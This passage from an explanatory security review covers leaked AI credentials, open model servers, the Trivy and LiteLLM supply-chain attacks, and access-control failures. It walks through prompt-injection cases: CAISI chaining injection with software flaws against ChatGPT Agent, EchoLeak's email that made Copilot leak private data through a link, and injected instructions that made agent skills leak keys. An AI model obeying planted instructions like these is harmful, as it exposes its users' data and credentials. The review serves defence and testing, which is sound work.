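A bundle can contain a key that the source code does not. Suppose the shop's programmers call the courier's key COURIER_KEY in the code and keep its value in a separate settings file. A scan of the source code for secrets finds only the name. When the build tool prepares the website, it may replace the name with the value, and every visitor then receives the key.

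Build tools make this replacement because some settings, such as the web address of the shop's API, have to reach the browser. They usually copy only settings whose names start with an agreed prefix, such as NEXT_PUBLIC_. But an add-on can override the rule, or a programmer can choose the wrong name. One owner told the researchers that a programmer had written PUBLIC_CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN instead of CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN.

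Demir and colleagues conclude that scans of source code miss most exposures on the web. This is plausible, but they did not examine the websites' source code. Programmers may have typed some of the keys directly into it, where a source scan would have caught them. Of the 40 owners who explained what had gone wrong, only eight blamed bundling. The 62% is therefore better read as the share of JavaScript exposures that were found in built files than as the share that a source scan would miss.

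Either way, a company should scan the finished files as well as the source, and stop the release if the scan finds a key. The scanner also has to decode text, since a third of the exposed keys were in a simple encoding. One owner admitted to scrambling a key to hide it from scanners.

### How long keys stay exposed

The researchers searched earlier copies of the same pages to find out how long the keys had been public. The average was 12 months, and some keys had been public for the full five years that the search covered.

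This average does not describe a typical exposure, because a search on one date is more likely to catch long exposures than short ones. If twelve keys a year are exposed for one month each and one key a year is exposed for twelve months, one short exposure and one long one will be visible on an average day, although only one exposure in thirteen lasts a year. The average also understates the full length of the exposures found, because they had not ended when the researchers measured them.

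The researchers then emailed the owners, reached about 1,700 websites, and checked the keys again.

| | Before notice | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Exposures whose key still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because some providers blocked the checks on whether keys worked. Within two weeks, half the exposures had disappeared from the websites, but only 26% of the keys that initially worked had stopped working. Many owners had evidently removed a key from a website without cancelling it, so anyone with a copy could still use it.

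By day 172, more keys had stopped working, but the number visible on websites had risen again. The researchers suspect that owners republished keys by accident. That could happen if someone deletes a key from a bundle but leaves the build settings unchanged, so the next build puts it back.

Emailing the owners probably caused most of the early removals. Without an email, only about 10% of keys had disappeared in the first month after exposure. But the study had no comparison group of owners who were not emailed, and the researchers also contacted large providers such as AWS, which may have prompted some of the cancellations.

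### Add-ons for AI agents

A skill is an add-on for an AI agent that contains written instructions for the model and often code for the agent to run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that listed 170,226 of them in February 2026.

The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills and searched for signs that the skills handled keys or passwords carelessly. This left 3,156 candidates, which they ran in isolation with fake keys. Each fake key had a unique marker so that the researchers could see where it went. They ran each candidate three times on an ordinary task and three times with a prompt injection in the material it had to read. Three reviewers then compared each suspicious skill's behavior with its description.

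The study found 1,708 issues in 520 skills, which made up 3.1% of the sample. The reviewers judged 83 of these skills malicious and 437 careless. The sample was random, so at the same rate the whole marketplace would have about 5,200 affected skills. The true number is probably higher, since the first search could miss a key that the code copied from one variable to another.

Printed debugging messages caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills. Programmers often print values, including keys, while testing a program. In an ordinary program, these messages appear on the programmer's screen or in a log, but an agent's software also adds whatever a skill prints to the model's prompt. The model may then repeat a printed key to a user or to an attacker who uses prompt injection. In 237 of the careless skills, the key leaked in at least one of the three runs with an injection but in no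 more than one of the three ordinary runs.

The remedy is to delete such messages before publication. The agent's software can also remove anything that looks like a key before the output reaches the model. Neither measure fully replaces a credential vault, which keeps the key away from the skill's code altogether.

Developers had written keys into the files of 107 of the careless skills, some of which also printed keys. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where keys were written into files, and the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills. The 91.6% does not cover printed keys, which affected far more skills. Some of the deleted keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the skills, where they would still work unless the owner had cancelled them.

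In about 72% of the cases with written-in keys, the developers' notes on their changes showed signs of AI assistance. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI coding tools spread the mistake, but the figure alone can't establish that, because AI assistance may be just as common among skills without such keys.

The tests show only that a key would have leaked under the test conditions, for skills from one marketplace. They also don't show that anyone stole a real user's key.

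### iPhone apps

In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for exposed access in free iPhone apps with AI features. They sampled 1,092 apps from the US App Store and could test the AI features of 444. They ran each app on a phone configured so they could read the app's encrypted traffic, sent a test message, and recorded the request. Then they resent the request once from a computer to see whether the server would answer.

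The server answered for 282 of the apps, or 64%. This figure combines three situations that differ in seriousness.

| What the app's request contained | Apps | What someone who copied it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's key | 54 | Use the developer's account with the provider |
| No key or login at all | 92 | Send requests through the developer's server |
| A token issued by the developer's server | 136 | Use that server as the app does, until the token expires |

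The third group is less alarming than the other two because any app that logs in its users sends something like a token, and phone owners can read their own phone's traffic. Such a token becomes a serious weakness if it gives too much access or lasts too long. The first two groups together contain 146 apps, or 33%. The AI provider's own key appeared in 12% of the apps.

Moving a key to a server does not by itself prevent unauthorized use, as the 92 apps without a login show. Their developers had followed the usual advice and kept the provider's key out of the app, but their servers forwarded requests from anyone. A stranger could therefore run up the developer's bill without seeing the key. A gateway with no authentication has the same fault.

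The researchers notified the developers and tested the 282 apps again after 90 days. Of these, 78 (28%) now refused the old request and 66 (23%) still accepted it. Another 83 had servers that no longer responded, and the rest returned errors or had reached a usage limit. The 72% reported as still exploitable in the paper's abstract includes every app that did not clearly refuse the request, even those whose servers no longer responded.

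Developers cancelled the exposed key in 15 of the 54 apps that had sent one, but added a login to only 12 of the 92 open servers. Cancelling a key is easier than adding a login, which means changing both the app and the server. Of the 66 apps that still accepted the old request, 30 used tokens. Some of these tokens had no expiry date, and one was valid for 100 years. Another was supposed to last an hour, but the server still accepted it 128 days after it had expired.

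The study probably missed some exposures, because every attempt to read the traffic of 85 apps failed. It also covered only free apps, and many of the affected ones were small, with a median of 16 user ratings. Searches of app files can miss keys too. *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (2025) reports that a tool based on a language model found an OpenAI key in a set of apps after earlier tools had missed it.

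### AI servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, has no login by default. That is reasonable while only the owner's computer can reach it, but not if the owner exposes it to the internet.

Researchers usually find such servers through search engines that contact internet addresses and record the replies. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched one of these engines for 15 AI-related programs and found 320,102 services in April 2025, 155,423 of them running Ollama. For 13 of the programs, they then sent requests without a login to a random sample of the services. The table shows the eight most common of these 13 programs.

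| Program | Services found | Share of sample that answered without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jan | 28,445 | 1.3% |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 0.3% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 14% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 11% |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 16% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 2.8% |

Many of the 320,102 services visible from the internet may therefore show strangers only a login page. If the sample rates hold for all services running the 13 programs, about 133,000 of 312,000 answered without a login, and 94% of those ran Ollama.

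An open server may have little for strangers to use. Only 57% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to requests to generate text, which suggests that about 89,000 servers in all would respond. Tailscale reports a much smaller count by the network company Cisco, in which about 80% of some 1,100 open Ollama servers had no model available. Strangers could still tamper with such a server, for example by uploading their own model.

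A scan also can't show whether a server is a hobbyist's spare computer or holds a company's private documents. Finding out would usually require using the server without permission. The harm could be a higher electricity bill in the first case and a serious data leak in the second.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 150,000, partly because they cover different periods. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites one search that found nearly 20,000 servers and a study that recorded 152,137 over 362 days. The larger total includes servers that were online only briefly, and may count a server again whenever its address changes.

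Companies that sell security products also publish counts, and they benefit if the problem looks large. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and that only 2% had an "HTTP authentication gate", which asks for a login before the server sends anything. Some of the other 98% may still have required a password, because many programs show everyone a page and ask for the password there. In the academic scan, for example, almost no Open WebUI services answered without a login.

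The security company Intruder counted about a million exposed AI targets, using a list built partly from web addresses that begin with words such as "ai" or "llm". Such a name doesn't show that a server runs a model or is open. The method also misses servers without a name, and Hou and colleagues found no valid domain name for more than 210,000 of the services they studied.

Academic scans also have gaps. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, has far too many addresses to scan them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) found a few Ollama servers on devices at the edges of networks, such as home routers. It warns against concluding that there are few elsewhere, because people seldom run models on such devices.

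### Who contacts an open server

Elzer and colleagues measured interest in open servers by running four decoys that imitated Ollama. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information such as the program's version or its list of models.

In another 56,063 requests, visitors asked a model to generate output. Most of these requests were trivial, such as multiplying numbers or repeating a word, and were probably meant to test whether the server worked. A few visitors tried to read private files or install software that mines cryptocurrency.

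The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent up to 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the typical visitor sent two or three. Some visitors were legitimate researchers and search engines. However, the decoys had no real model and could give only prepared answers, so anyone looking for free computing would soon have left. The experiment shows that strangers find open servers and that some try to break in, but it did not measure how often they succeed on real ones. Scans can also overcount open servers, since they could easily have included these decoys.

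### The market for resold access

Access to a good model costs money, so people can profit by reselling access that someone else pays for. A reseller runs a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests to an AI provider using the reseller's accounts or keys. The relay looks like an ordinary API to customers. The reseller can charge less than the provider if the access was free or stolen. The owner of a stolen key may face a large bill. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Sysdig that put the potential loss from one theft at more than $46,000 a day.

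Measurements of this market mainly cover the abuse of free access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 513 open-source projects that turn free AI services into APIs. Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. The projects drew on 64 services, most often the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 prohibited at least one practice that the projects depend on, such as automated access, account sharing or reselling.

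The projects connected to these services in 1,588 ways, and 19% of these allowed choosing or switching between several accounts. Using several accounts gets around a limit on free use, just as it gets around a rate limit.

These numbers describe published software, not sales. A project may have thousands of users or none, and its operator may run it only for private use. The study also excludes projects that rely solely on developer APIs or paid subscriptions, so it can't show how many stolen API keys people buy and sell.

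The study cites two examples of this abuse. The identity company Okta analysed a service called Poison Claude, which advertised cheap access to AI models through pooled promotional credits from AWS. The web company Vercel reported a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a free model for programming tools.

Strangers could misuse the shop's support assistant in the same way without stealing a key. They could send it programming questions through the website, and the shop would pay the hosted model's provider for the answers. A scan for exposed secrets would not detect this. The shop could reduce the cost by answering only signed-in customers, limiting the length of replies and capping each customer's daily use.

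## Case reports: flaws and attacks that testing missed

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks on its own computer. In July 2025, OpenAI and CAISI began testing its security together, and CAISI found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that CAISI at first thought attackers could not use the flaws because of the product's other protections. CAISI's experts then got past those protections by combining the flaws with prompt injection.

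Under certain circumstances, the complete attack would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, so an attacker who could repeat it would probably succeed within a few attempts.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, and its account mentions no attacks on real users. But the test probably came too late to count as a check before release. CAISI used its early access to the agent to learn how the system was built and did its red teaming on the released version, so customers were probably already using a product with both flaws.

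The prompt injection tests described in the agent's system card measured how often the model ignored planted instructions. Much of the other red teaming concerned biological misuse, on which OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns. Neither kind of test would necessarily reveal an ordinary software flaw, and conventional security testers might have dismissed the two flaws CAISI found as harmless. CAISI's team included experts in both AI and conventional security.

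The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, before and after the agent's launch. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, OpenAI made changes, and the institute tested again. Some of the vulnerabilities were in the product's configuration and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, a kind of fault that may appear only when the whole product is tested.

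Testing can also do harm. OpenAI's pre-release tests affected outside systems in July 2026, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026.

### Why most published cases are failures

Companies rarely publish successful tests like CAISI's. A company that fixes a flaw before release has little reason to tell anyone, whereas a flaw that harms customers is hard to keep secret. Published cases therefore make testing look less effective than it is.

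Case reports also don't include how many companies use a practice, so they can't show how often it leads to harm. Suppose ten companies report break-ins through a scanner in their release process. If 20 companies use such scanners, the practice is extremely dangerous, but if 200,000 do, it may prevent far more harm than it causes.

### The tampered scanner

Trivy is an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Developers often run it in a release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish each new version of a program. In March 2026, attackers turned Trivy into a tool for stealing credentials from those pipelines.

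The attack had begun in late February. Trivy's maintainers disclosed it on 1 March and replaced their credentials over several days. According to their advisory, published as GitHub's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), the attackers could have copied the new credentials using an old one that still worked. To prevent this, the maintainers would have had to cancel all the old credentials at once, even if that interrupted their work.

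On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy through its usual channels. They also altered two add-ons that run Trivy on GitHub. Developers usually select an add-on's version by its tag, a label that points to a specific state of the code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags in one add-on, and all 7 in the other, to code that stole credentials. In the first add-on, this code ran before the normal scan, so developers could still get a report that looked normal.

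The maintainers removed the malicious program after about 3 hours, but one add-on remained unsafe for about 12. On 22 March, the attackers used another stolen credential to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for packaged software. These stayed available for about 10 hours.

The unaffected tag belonged to a release that GitHub had locked against changes. The maintainers had turned on the locking feature at the start of March. It protected existing releases but did not stop the attackers from publishing a new one.

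### The malicious LiteLLM versions

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets programs use models from many AI providers. Its release pipeline included a Trivy scan. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that the pipeline installed the newest Trivy on each run without checking that the file was the expected one.

That alone would not have let the attackers publish anything. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two other causes: all steps in the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The tampered scanner could therefore read the token for PyPI, the main public site for Python packages.

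The attackers used this token on 24 March, five days after the first malicious Trivy release. They uploaded the first malicious LiteLLM release, version 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) dates the public warning about Trivy, a CVE record, to 21:47 the previous evening, about 13 hours before the first upload. If LiteLLM's team had seen the record and cancelled the token that night, the attackers could not have used it.

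The attackers uploaded the malicious packages directly to PyPI and left LiteLLM's main code unchanged, so reviewing or scanning the source code would not have revealed the attack. Checking each file's hash would not have helped either. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that a matching hash shows only that a file is the one PyPI advertised. PyPI was advertising the malicious file because the attackers had published it with real credentials.

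Both versions searched a computer for secrets such as passwords and cloud credentials, and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 did it whenever Python started, even to run an unrelated program.

Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident. He was using an MCP add-on in the code editor Cursor, and the add-on installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until his computer crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Published cases probably overrepresent attacks with such mistakes.

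The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Snyk counted 88 automated comments on the public GitHub report, posted from 73 accounts in 102 seconds. The attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report. Other users opened a second report and spread the news on discussion sites. A company that watched only the project's page could have mistaken the problem for a false alarm.

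### How long the packages were available

Published accounts disagree on when PyPI quarantined the packages, which stopped further downloads.

| Account | Time available | Approximate end (UTC) | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | 11:19 | – |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 | Over 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | 13:38 | – |

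PyPI's figure is the most reliable because its staff carried out the quarantine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also says the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, or at about 11:58. This fits Snyk's timeline, in which McMahon posted his public warning at 11:48. The two shorter figures would mean PyPI acted before anyone had reported a problem.

The download counts are easier to reconcile. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted downloads only up to 11:25, at about 1,000 a minute. PyPI's total covers a much longer period and averages about 780 a minute. Both counts can therefore be roughly right, but FutureSearch's stops too early.

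LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a third period, telling anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. LiteLLM says the packages had been deleted by 16:00. Using that time gives users a sensible safety margin, but it doesn't mean that the packages were available for over five hours.

The harm is less certain than the timing. Downloads can outnumber victims, since one company's automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists 434,000 affected pipelines and over 2,500 affected organisations, but it doesn't show how many of those organisations lost credentials or suffered a later break-in. FutureSearch reports minimal damage to itself and no leak of its users' data.

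### Fixed versions, isolated scanners and short-lived publishing rights

Three changes to LiteLLM's pipeline would each have interrupted the March attack at a different point.

| Remedy | Effect on the March attack | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed version of the scanner | The pipeline would have kept using a clean copy of Trivy | The fixed version may itself contain a flaw or load something that changes |
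| Run the scanner without access to secrets | The tampered Trivy would have found no publishing token | The scanner can still read the code and give a false report |
| Use short-lived publishing rights | The attackers would have had no permanent token to use five days later | Someone who controls the release pipeline can still publish |

Fixing a version, called pinning, works best if the developer records the hash of the exact code, because an attacker who controls the project can move a tag to different code. Everything that the pinned code loads must also be pinned. Some developers had pinned the main Trivy add-on by its hash but chosen a copy from before April 2025, which loaded the second add-on by its tag, so they could still have run the malicious code.

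Pinning also protects the people who install a package. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of its gateway) used pinned dependencies, and LiteLLM says the image's users were not affected. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) would have allowed one of the malicious versions to be installed. A company that uses such a package can still protect itself by keeping a lock file, which records the version and hash of every dependency.

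Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a rule that refuses any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI removed them within hours. It would also delay an urgent fix, so some update tools exempt fixes for known vulnerabilities. A cooldown works only if someone else discovers the problem first, as happened here when a person who had installed the package on the day it appeared discovered the attack.

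A company can also avoid some attacks by using fewer dependencies. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including Mistral's official Python library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of using the library.

Separating the scanner from the secrets is the most general of the three remedies, because it works even if nobody knows that the scanner is unsafe. A scanner has to read code but doesn't need to publish anything. After the attack, LiteLLM began running its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, each with only the credentials it needs.

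Under PyPI's Trusted Publishing system, a project names the pipeline that may publish its packages, and PyPI gives that pipeline a temporary token for each release. LiteLLM adopted this system after the attack. FutureSearch argues that it would have prevented the attack, since the attackers would have had to take over the pipeline itself rather than just steal a PyPI token.

### The October attack on LiteLLM's pipeline

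Attackers did take over LiteLLM's pipeline seven months later, and on 21 October 2026 it built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when someone mistakenly put a settings file containing a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to an internal system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents.

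LiteLLM noticed the mistake quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the exposure. Many of the website owners whom Demir and colleagues notified also failed to cancel their exposed keys.

The agent system needed access to GitHub because its agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM had given it a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, rather than an account limited to that task. The attacker copied this token, which gave control of all the company's repositories, and then used it to steal the tokens of two engineers.

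The remaining controls slowed the attack but did not stop it. The attacker first proposed a change to the release process but couldn't get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. Publishing normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release updates faster. Any two engineers could now approve a release, and the attacker had tokens belonging to two of them.

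Restoring the device rule would help only if the owner's account couldn't remove it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed it with the owner's token. The more important remedies were to cancel the exposed key and give the agents an account with fewer rights.

LiteLLM noticed the malicious version after about 80 minutes. PyPI downloads stopped 1 hour 43 minutes after publication. LiteLLM removed the Docker images after 2 hours 40 minutes, which took longer because the company had to wake the people who had access to them. Unlike in March, the official Docker images were also malicious, so pinned dependencies inside an image no longer protected its users. Checking the signature could not reveal the problem because the real pipeline had signed the release.

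*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen AWS credentials. This use of the credentials is the clearest evidence of harm from either attack, though no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in by 26 October. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

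LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived signing credentials. Outside experts have also audited its code. They and independent researchers have reported flaws in the gateway itself.

### EchoLeak

The LiteLLM attacks depended on stolen credentials, but an attacker can also combine weaknesses in several of a product's protections. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could obtain some of this information by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

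The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with private material. Instructions in the email made the model put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser then contacted that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had protections at each stage, but each had a gap. The filter for prompt injections missed instructions that looked like an ordinary message to the employee. The check that removed links to outside websites didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser could load content only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other websites.

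Testing each protection separately could have given false confidence, because an attacker can look for gaps in one protection at a time and then combine them into a single attack. If the three protections each independently stopped 90% of random attacks, only one in 1,000 would get through, but that rate doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for gaps this way.

A test of the whole product would check directly for the harm. Testers could put a made-up secret in an employee's mailbox, send the employee an email from outside, ask Copilot ordinary questions and record every request that leaves the browser. The test fails if the secret appears in any request, whichever protection was at fault. The product can limit the damage from gaps that testers miss by keeping text from outsiders away from private documents, or by stopping answers from loading anything from the internet.

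Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and said no customers had been affected. The fix took months, perhaps because several protections needed work, compared with one business day for ChatGPT Agent.

The shop's support assistant could have a similar flaw. It reads files from customers and can look up their orders, and the website displays its answers in a browser. A reviewer who examined only the order lookup would see it return the right customer's order. The leak would happen later, if the browser loaded an image from an address containing the customer's details.

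### A shared MCP flaw

When many products use the same component, a wrong assumption about it can create the same flaw in all of them. In April 2026, OX Security reported such a problem in Anthropic's software kit for MCP. A product can start a tool on its own computer by giving the kit a command, and the kit runs any command it receives.

That is reasonable if only the computer's owner can choose the command. It becomes a vulnerability if a product runs on a shared server and lets users add tools, because a user can then supply a command unrelated to any tool. The kit's developers may assume that the product checks the command, while the product's developers assume that the kit is safe to call. Each team's tests can then pass without revealing the vulnerability if nobody tests the kit and the product together.

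A flaw in LiteLLM's gateway let users with a valid API key run commands on the server through the functions for adding and testing MCP tools. A key meant for sending requests to AI models could therefore give its holder control of a server that stores the keys to those models. LiteLLM stresses that nobody could exploit the flaw without a key. Its fix restricts the functions to administrators.

A dependency scan can identify products that use an affected version of the kit, but it can't show whether users can choose the command. That requires tracing the command from the user's request to the kit, much as a static analyser traces a file name to the disk. Products that let only their owners choose commands may be safe with the same version, so counting every product that uses it would overstate the number of vulnerable ones.

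## Case reports: failures of access control

EchoLeak combined gaps in several protections. Most published failures of access control were much simpler, such as a database that required no login, or a password set to 123456.

Outside researchers found and reported all the cases below. They usually looked at just enough data to confirm the problem, so they viewed a tiny fraction of the records anyone could have reached. Only the owner's logs can show whether someone else accessed the data first, and owners rarely publish those logs.

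### Databases without a working login

In January 2025, just after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, the security company Wiz checked how much of DeepSeek's infrastructure was visible from the internet. Within minutes, Wiz found a database that required no password. It had identified about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses, most of them harmless, but two also accepted connections on ports other than the standard ones for web traffic, and these led to the database.

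The database stored logs from DeepSeek's services. One table had more than a million entries, including users' chats and API keys in plain text. Anyone who connected had full control of the database and could read or change its contents. Wiz says it only listed what was there. DeepSeek promptly closed the database, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025).

A million log entries could come from far fewer than a million users, because one chat can produce many entries. The earliest entry was dated 6 January, but that doesn't show when the database became publicly accessible. Wiz's findings also don't show whether anyone else copied the data.

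Either a password or a firewall that accepted connections only from DeepSeek's own servers would have prevented the exposure. DeepSeek could have found the problem by scanning every port on all its addresses from outside, but not by testing the chatbot. Leaving keys and chats out of the logs would have made the mistake much less harmful.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made a similar mistake a year later. It kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service that a visitor's browser can contact directly. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes finding the database's address and key in the website's JavaScript. This is normal for Supabase, because the key identifies the project rather than the visitor. Supabase protects data through row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so anyone with the public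 key could read and change everything.

Moltbook's mistake left about 4.75 million records accessible, including API tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. Some conversations contained OpenAI API keys, so the mistake also exposed accounts at OpenAI.

Strangers could also edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Agents read these posts, so an attacker could have used them to send prompt injections to thousands of agents at once. Wiz says it later deleted all the data it had accessed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

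Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook had secured its most sensitive tables by 23:29. Three more rounds of fixes, the last at 01:00 the next day, secured other tables and stopped strangers from editing posts. The response was fast, but each fix covered only the tables that someone had already noticed were exposed. Blocking access to every table by default, then allowing only what the website needed, would have secured them all at once.

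A secret scanner could have found Moltbook's key, but the website needed the key, so removing it would have been the wrong fix. The right test before launch was to request private data as an unauthorized user and check that the database denied the request.

### A guessable password and a missing ownership check

McDonald's restaurants recruit staff through a website called McHire, where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. The company Paradox.ai makes both. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining McHire after reading complaints about Olivia's nonsensical answers. They describe the results in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. (An IDOR, or insecure direct object reference, is another name for missing object-level authorization.)

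Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and entered 123456 as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants.

The hiring website gave each chat a number, and the researchers' own test application was about number 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another applicant's name, contact details and a token for logging in as that person. The server checked that the researchers were logged in, but not that the applicant had applied to their restaurant.

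| McHire chat records | Number |
|---|---|
| Reachable | More than 64 million |
| Downloaded by the researchers | 7 |
| Downloaded and containing personal data | 5 |

The number of people exposed is uncertain. Carroll and Curry refer to more than 64 million applicants, but Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal data. If that is right, fewer than about 32 million records held personal data. Paradox also says the system protected sensitive data such as Social Security numbers.

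McDonald's called the effect limited because the researchers viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. But the researchers chose to stop at five, and the flaw would have let a thief view more.

Paradox is confident that nobody else used the test account, which had been idle since 2019, but other accounts could also have exploited the missing check. Carroll and Curry say that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could do so, which would include restaurant managers. Paradox says that only the researchers viewed candidates' information, but the records it cites concern the test account. To rule out theft, it would have to examine every account's requests for applicants' records.

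Closing the old account would have kept Carroll and Curry out, but the ownership check matters more because it protects applicants from every account. A rate limit would have been a useful backup, because at one request per second a single account would have needed about two years to copy 64 million records.

Paradox acknowledges that its penetration tests, in which people attack a system with permission, missed the flaw. It had also passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, in 2019. When KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, asked how it had passed, Paradox replied that it had not held contractors to its internal standards at the time. Such audits mainly examine a company's procedures, so passing one doesn't show that the server checks ownership on every request.

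KrebsOnSecurity describes a separate theft in June 2025, when malware on a Paradox developer's computer stole hundreds of passwords. The developer had at one time used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox says that few of the passwords still worked and that it has required a second login step since 2020. But the malware also took cookies, which keep a user logged in, and some had expiry dates six months away. A thief with a working cookie may be able to skip both the password and the second step. Shorter sessions reduce this risk, and so does cancelling all of a user's sessions after an infection.

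The researchers reported the McHire flaws on 30 June, and the password stopped working within two hours. They had struggled to find anyone to tell, because Paradox published no security contact. The company has since added one and announced a bug bounty.

### A leaked key that nobody cancelled

On 2 March 2025, an automated scanner run by the security company GitGuardian found an API key for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in a settings file on GitHub. The scanner emailed the programmer who had published the file, as it does for every leak it finds. The programmer's address ended in x.ai, but the email was one of hundreds sent to developers at that time, and nobody at GitGuardian looked into it.

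Almost two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the key and wrote about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then found that it still worked. On 30 April it spent several hours looking for a security contact at xAI before sending a report. xAI replied 12 hours later and asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through xAI's bug bounty site. A few hours after that, someone deleted the files from GitHub and cancelled the key.

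GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, and one had "spacex" in its name. GitGuardian inferred from such names that xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, but it did not query the models to check. Caturegli saw no sign that the key could reach user data. xAI did not comment, so there is no public record of whether anyone else used the key.

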